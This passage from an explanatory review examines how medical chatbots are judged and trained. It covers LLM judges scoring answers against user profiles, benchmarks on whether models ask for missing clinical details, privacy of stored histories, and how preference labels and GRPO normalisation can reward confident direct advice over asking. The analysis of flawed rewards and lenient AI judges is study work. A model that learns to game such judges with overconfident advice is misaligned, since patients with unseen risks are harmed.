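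Roy Chowdhury and Garimella stress that the information needed to avoid harm was usually already in the user's history. But ChatGPT couldn't always have used it, since it had no memory between conversations before 2024. The scores are therefore better evidence of the harm an adviser who knew the history could have avoided than of ChatGPT ignoring information it had.

### How far to trust the judge

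No clinician checked the safety scores. One of the researchers read 400 conversations and found a concrete problem in each of the 128 that the judge had rated high-risk. That check doesn't show how many risky replies the judge missed, and it covered only the scores given without a profile.

The two sets of instructions also differed. With the profile, the judge had to consider how each part of the user's life might add risk, and it could take a point off for a highly vulnerable user or add one for a user with strong resources. Losing one point moves a conversation from 4 (acceptable) to 3 (high-risk).

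Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defend the result by noting that the three component ratings also moved towards greater risk, although their scales were the same both times. Changes in those ratings explain 87.5% of the variation in how far the overall score moved. The extra rule could still have had an effect, because taking the same deduction from everyone's score wouldn't lower that percentage. The shift in the component ratings is better evidence, but the instruction to look for vulnerabilities could have influenced those ratings too.

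A useful control would give the judge another user's profile, or one containing only irrelevant facts. If the scores fell just as far, the judge would be reacting to the mere presence of personal detail. The prescription checkers in MedGuardBench seemed to react this way when they flagged most real patients.

Some profiles may also describe the wrong person. Only 46% to 64% of the health conversations were clearly about the user's own health, and some women asked on behalf of a child or another dependent. GPT-5-mini was instructed to extract information as if the whole conversation described one user, so a child's asthma could end up in the mother's profile.

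### The same answers, with and without a profile

The scoring method comes from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which used it in a more controlled experiment. People with professional experience in health or finance invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that contained no personal details. Another model, o3, then scored each answer once for a generic user and once for a particular user profile.

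o3 gave the answers about 5 out of 7 without a user profile, about 3 for highly vulnerable users, and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. Adding a profile therefore doesn't always lower the score, which partly answers the concern about personal detail. But nobody compared o3's scores with experts' scores either.

Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five personal facts to the questions and collected new answers. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score given by a judge who didn't have the user's profile. Ordinary users said they would share nearly the same facts that professionals ranked as most relevant. But both groups ranked a fixed list of 14 broad factors, so the result doesn't show that a patient would think to mention taking warfarin.

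### What a question is worth

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why a chatbot should often ask before it advises. Direct advice scores 1 for the 90% of patients it suits and −20 for the 10% it endangers, while cautious advice scores 0.4 for everyone. Asking subtracts 0.1 but reveals the missing fact, so the chatbot can then give direct advice to the first group and cautious advice to the second. The average score is −1.1 for direct advice, 0.4 for cautious advice and 0.84 for asking first.

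| Reply | Suited patients (90%) | Endangered patients (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | 1 | −20 | −1.1 |
| Cautious advice | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 |

Asking is the best choice by a wide margin. With the other numbers unchanged, it beats direct advice whenever more than about 1 patient in 200 is in danger. But the chatbot has to ask the right question. If it asks six questions when only one matters, it loses 0.6, which leaves 0.34, slightly less than it would get for cautious advice.

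Suppose the people labelling the training data picture a typical patient. They consider only the values in the first column, so they prefer direct advice to both alternatives. A reward model trained on their labels learns the same preference, and the policy learns to answer immediately.

Better-informed labellers wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose each labeller knows the full history of one randomly chosen patient, but the reward model sees only the question. Labellers would still prefer direct advice to asking in 90% of comparisons, so the reward model would learn to score direct advice higher. Preference labels record which reply won but not by how much, so they omit that direct advice's rare loss is 20 times as large as its usual gain. If labellers rated the replies on a scale that reflected the size of the harm, and the model learned the average rating, it would rank the three replies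 correctly.

### Do current models ask?

HealthBench includes a group of conversations called context-seeking. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe it as testing whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Google's AI Overviews earned 35.2% of the accuracy and completeness points on these conversations. That figure excludes the context-awareness criteria, which cover asking for missing details.

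The original benchmark no longer separates the best models well. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) dropped it from a comparison because eight models of very different strength had similar scores. The collaboration instead used HealthBench Professional, which has 525 queries from clinicians, and sorted the grading criteria by what they assess. The table shows the weighted percentage of criteria that some models met.

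| Model | Gathering information | Medical accuracy | Adapting to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.2 | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7 | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.0 | 75.1 | 85.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.1 | 74.0 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.2 | 66.5 | 72.8 |
| Median of the top 10 | 66.1 | 72.4 | 79.7 |

Seven of the ten models scored lowest on gathering information, one of eight categories. They were considerably better at adapting to the context they were given than at asking for missing context. Clinicians probably leave out less information than patients do, so the scores may not apply to questions from the public.

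Medical training doesn't necessarily make a model ask for missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models triage reports of patient safety incidents, and includes 1,362 cases with a missing fact. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models mostly asked around one question per case, while the three medical models almost never asked any. Llama 3.1 8B asked four or more questions in most cases but seldom identified what was missing, so the number of questions asked would be a poor reward.

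AI judges may also rate answers too highly when the model doesn't ask for missing information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. On average, four AI judges rated Claude Opus 4.8's answers overconfident 8% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 32% of the time.

Two independent clinicians then assessed 50 of the answers. One judged that 52% handled the missing information appropriately and the other judged that 70% did, while the four AI judges' figures ranged from 66% to 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four AI judges approved. The sample is small, and many of the messages broke off in the middle of a word, which is an unusually obvious sign that something is missing. But a policy rewarded by these judges would often get credit for answers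 that a clinician considers too confident.

### Answers based on a user's health data

A chatbot with access to health records and data from wearable devices needs to ask the patient fewer questions. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system from Google with three specialised agents, all built on Gemini 2.0. One analyses the user's data, one supplies medical knowledge, and one acts as a health coach. A coordinating program decides which agents handle each question.

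One sample question is whether a blood pressure of 137 over 83 is fine. For an older adult with diabetes, the answer depends on their general health, so the system needs the rest of the record. In another example, a user asks about their biggest sleep problem. The system reports that deep sleep makes up only about 12.7% of the night, then asks about bedtime habits, which the data can't show, before it gives specific advice.

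Seventeen ordinary users rated two versions of the medical agent on how well their answers to 50 questions fitted the user. Five physicians also rated how well each version interpreted the health data of 30 personas. Heydari and colleagues report an advantage for each of the specialised agents. But an answer can seem personal because it quotes the user's step count, even if the advice would suit anyone. Counterfactual pairs of health records would be a stricter test.

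### The costs of asking and remembering

People often like it when a chatbot asks them clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two Google chatbots. One asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, and the other in 8%. Participants found the first more helpful and better tailored to them, but on average they had no preference about which to use next time. Conversations with the first were also longer, at 4.5 turns compared with 3.7. The two chatbots had different screen layouts, which may have affected the ratings. The study measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was safer.

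A chatbot's questions help only if people notice them. In an earlier round of interviews, the chatbot placed its questions within or after long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any directly. Asking many questions at once can also put people off, and chatbots lose points for this on the grading scale in *PatientAgentBench* (2026).

In an emergency, asking a question can do far more harm than a penalty of 0.1 reflects. Someone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance before answering questions about their medicines. One HealthBench conversation concerns a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen is falling, and its rubric gives points for not asking for unnecessary context. Physicians often disagree about whether a reply should seek more context, so rewards for asking will also be noisy.

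Stored histories spare people from repeating themselves, but a profile can also reveal an abortion or a psychiatric illness to an employer, a relative or a thief. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. Training a reward model on real histories would also mean copying them into a training set, which needs separate consent.

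Old facts can mislead as well. The profiles in the four-country study gain facts but never drop them. If a user said two years ago that she was pregnant, a scorer might still mark down an answer that recommends ibuprofen today. Stored facts therefore need dates, and the chatbot should ask whether some of them are still true.

### Training on whole conversations

A reward for a single reply can't properly value a question. If a reply only asks about the patient's other medicines, a judge who sees nothing else will notice that it gives no advice but can't see how the question improves the advice that comes later. The reward has to come after the final advice.

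One way to do this is to simulate patients, each with a full profile that the judge can see but the policy can't. The policy has to learn the relevant facts by asking, much as the colon cancer model had to request facts from a record. The simulated patient shouldn't volunteer everything, and should sometimes ignore a question or not know the answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes essential questions from useful ones and gives credit for an essential question even if the patient can't answer it. Both rules would help here.

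Each counterfactual pair would consist of two patients who send the same opening message but differ in one hidden fact. If only one of them takes warfarin, no single first answer about ibuprofen suits both, so the policy can do better by asking. Control pairs, in which the hidden difference doesn't affect the right answer, would discourage needless questions.

Even with a perfect reward, GRPO could train the policy not to ask. Suppose it compares one direct, one cautious and one asking conversation for each patient, using the values from the earlier table. For a suited patient, the advantages are 0.89, −1.40 and 0.51, in that order. For an endangered patient, they are −1.41, 0.71 and 0.70. If 90% of patients are suited and 10% are endangered, the average advantage is 0.66 for direct advice and 0.53 for asking, so training favours direct advice.

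This happens because dividing by each group's standard deviation shrinks a loss of 20 to about the size of an ordinary difference in quality. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Khosravi and colleagues did for their prescription checkers, keeps that loss large and ranks asking first.
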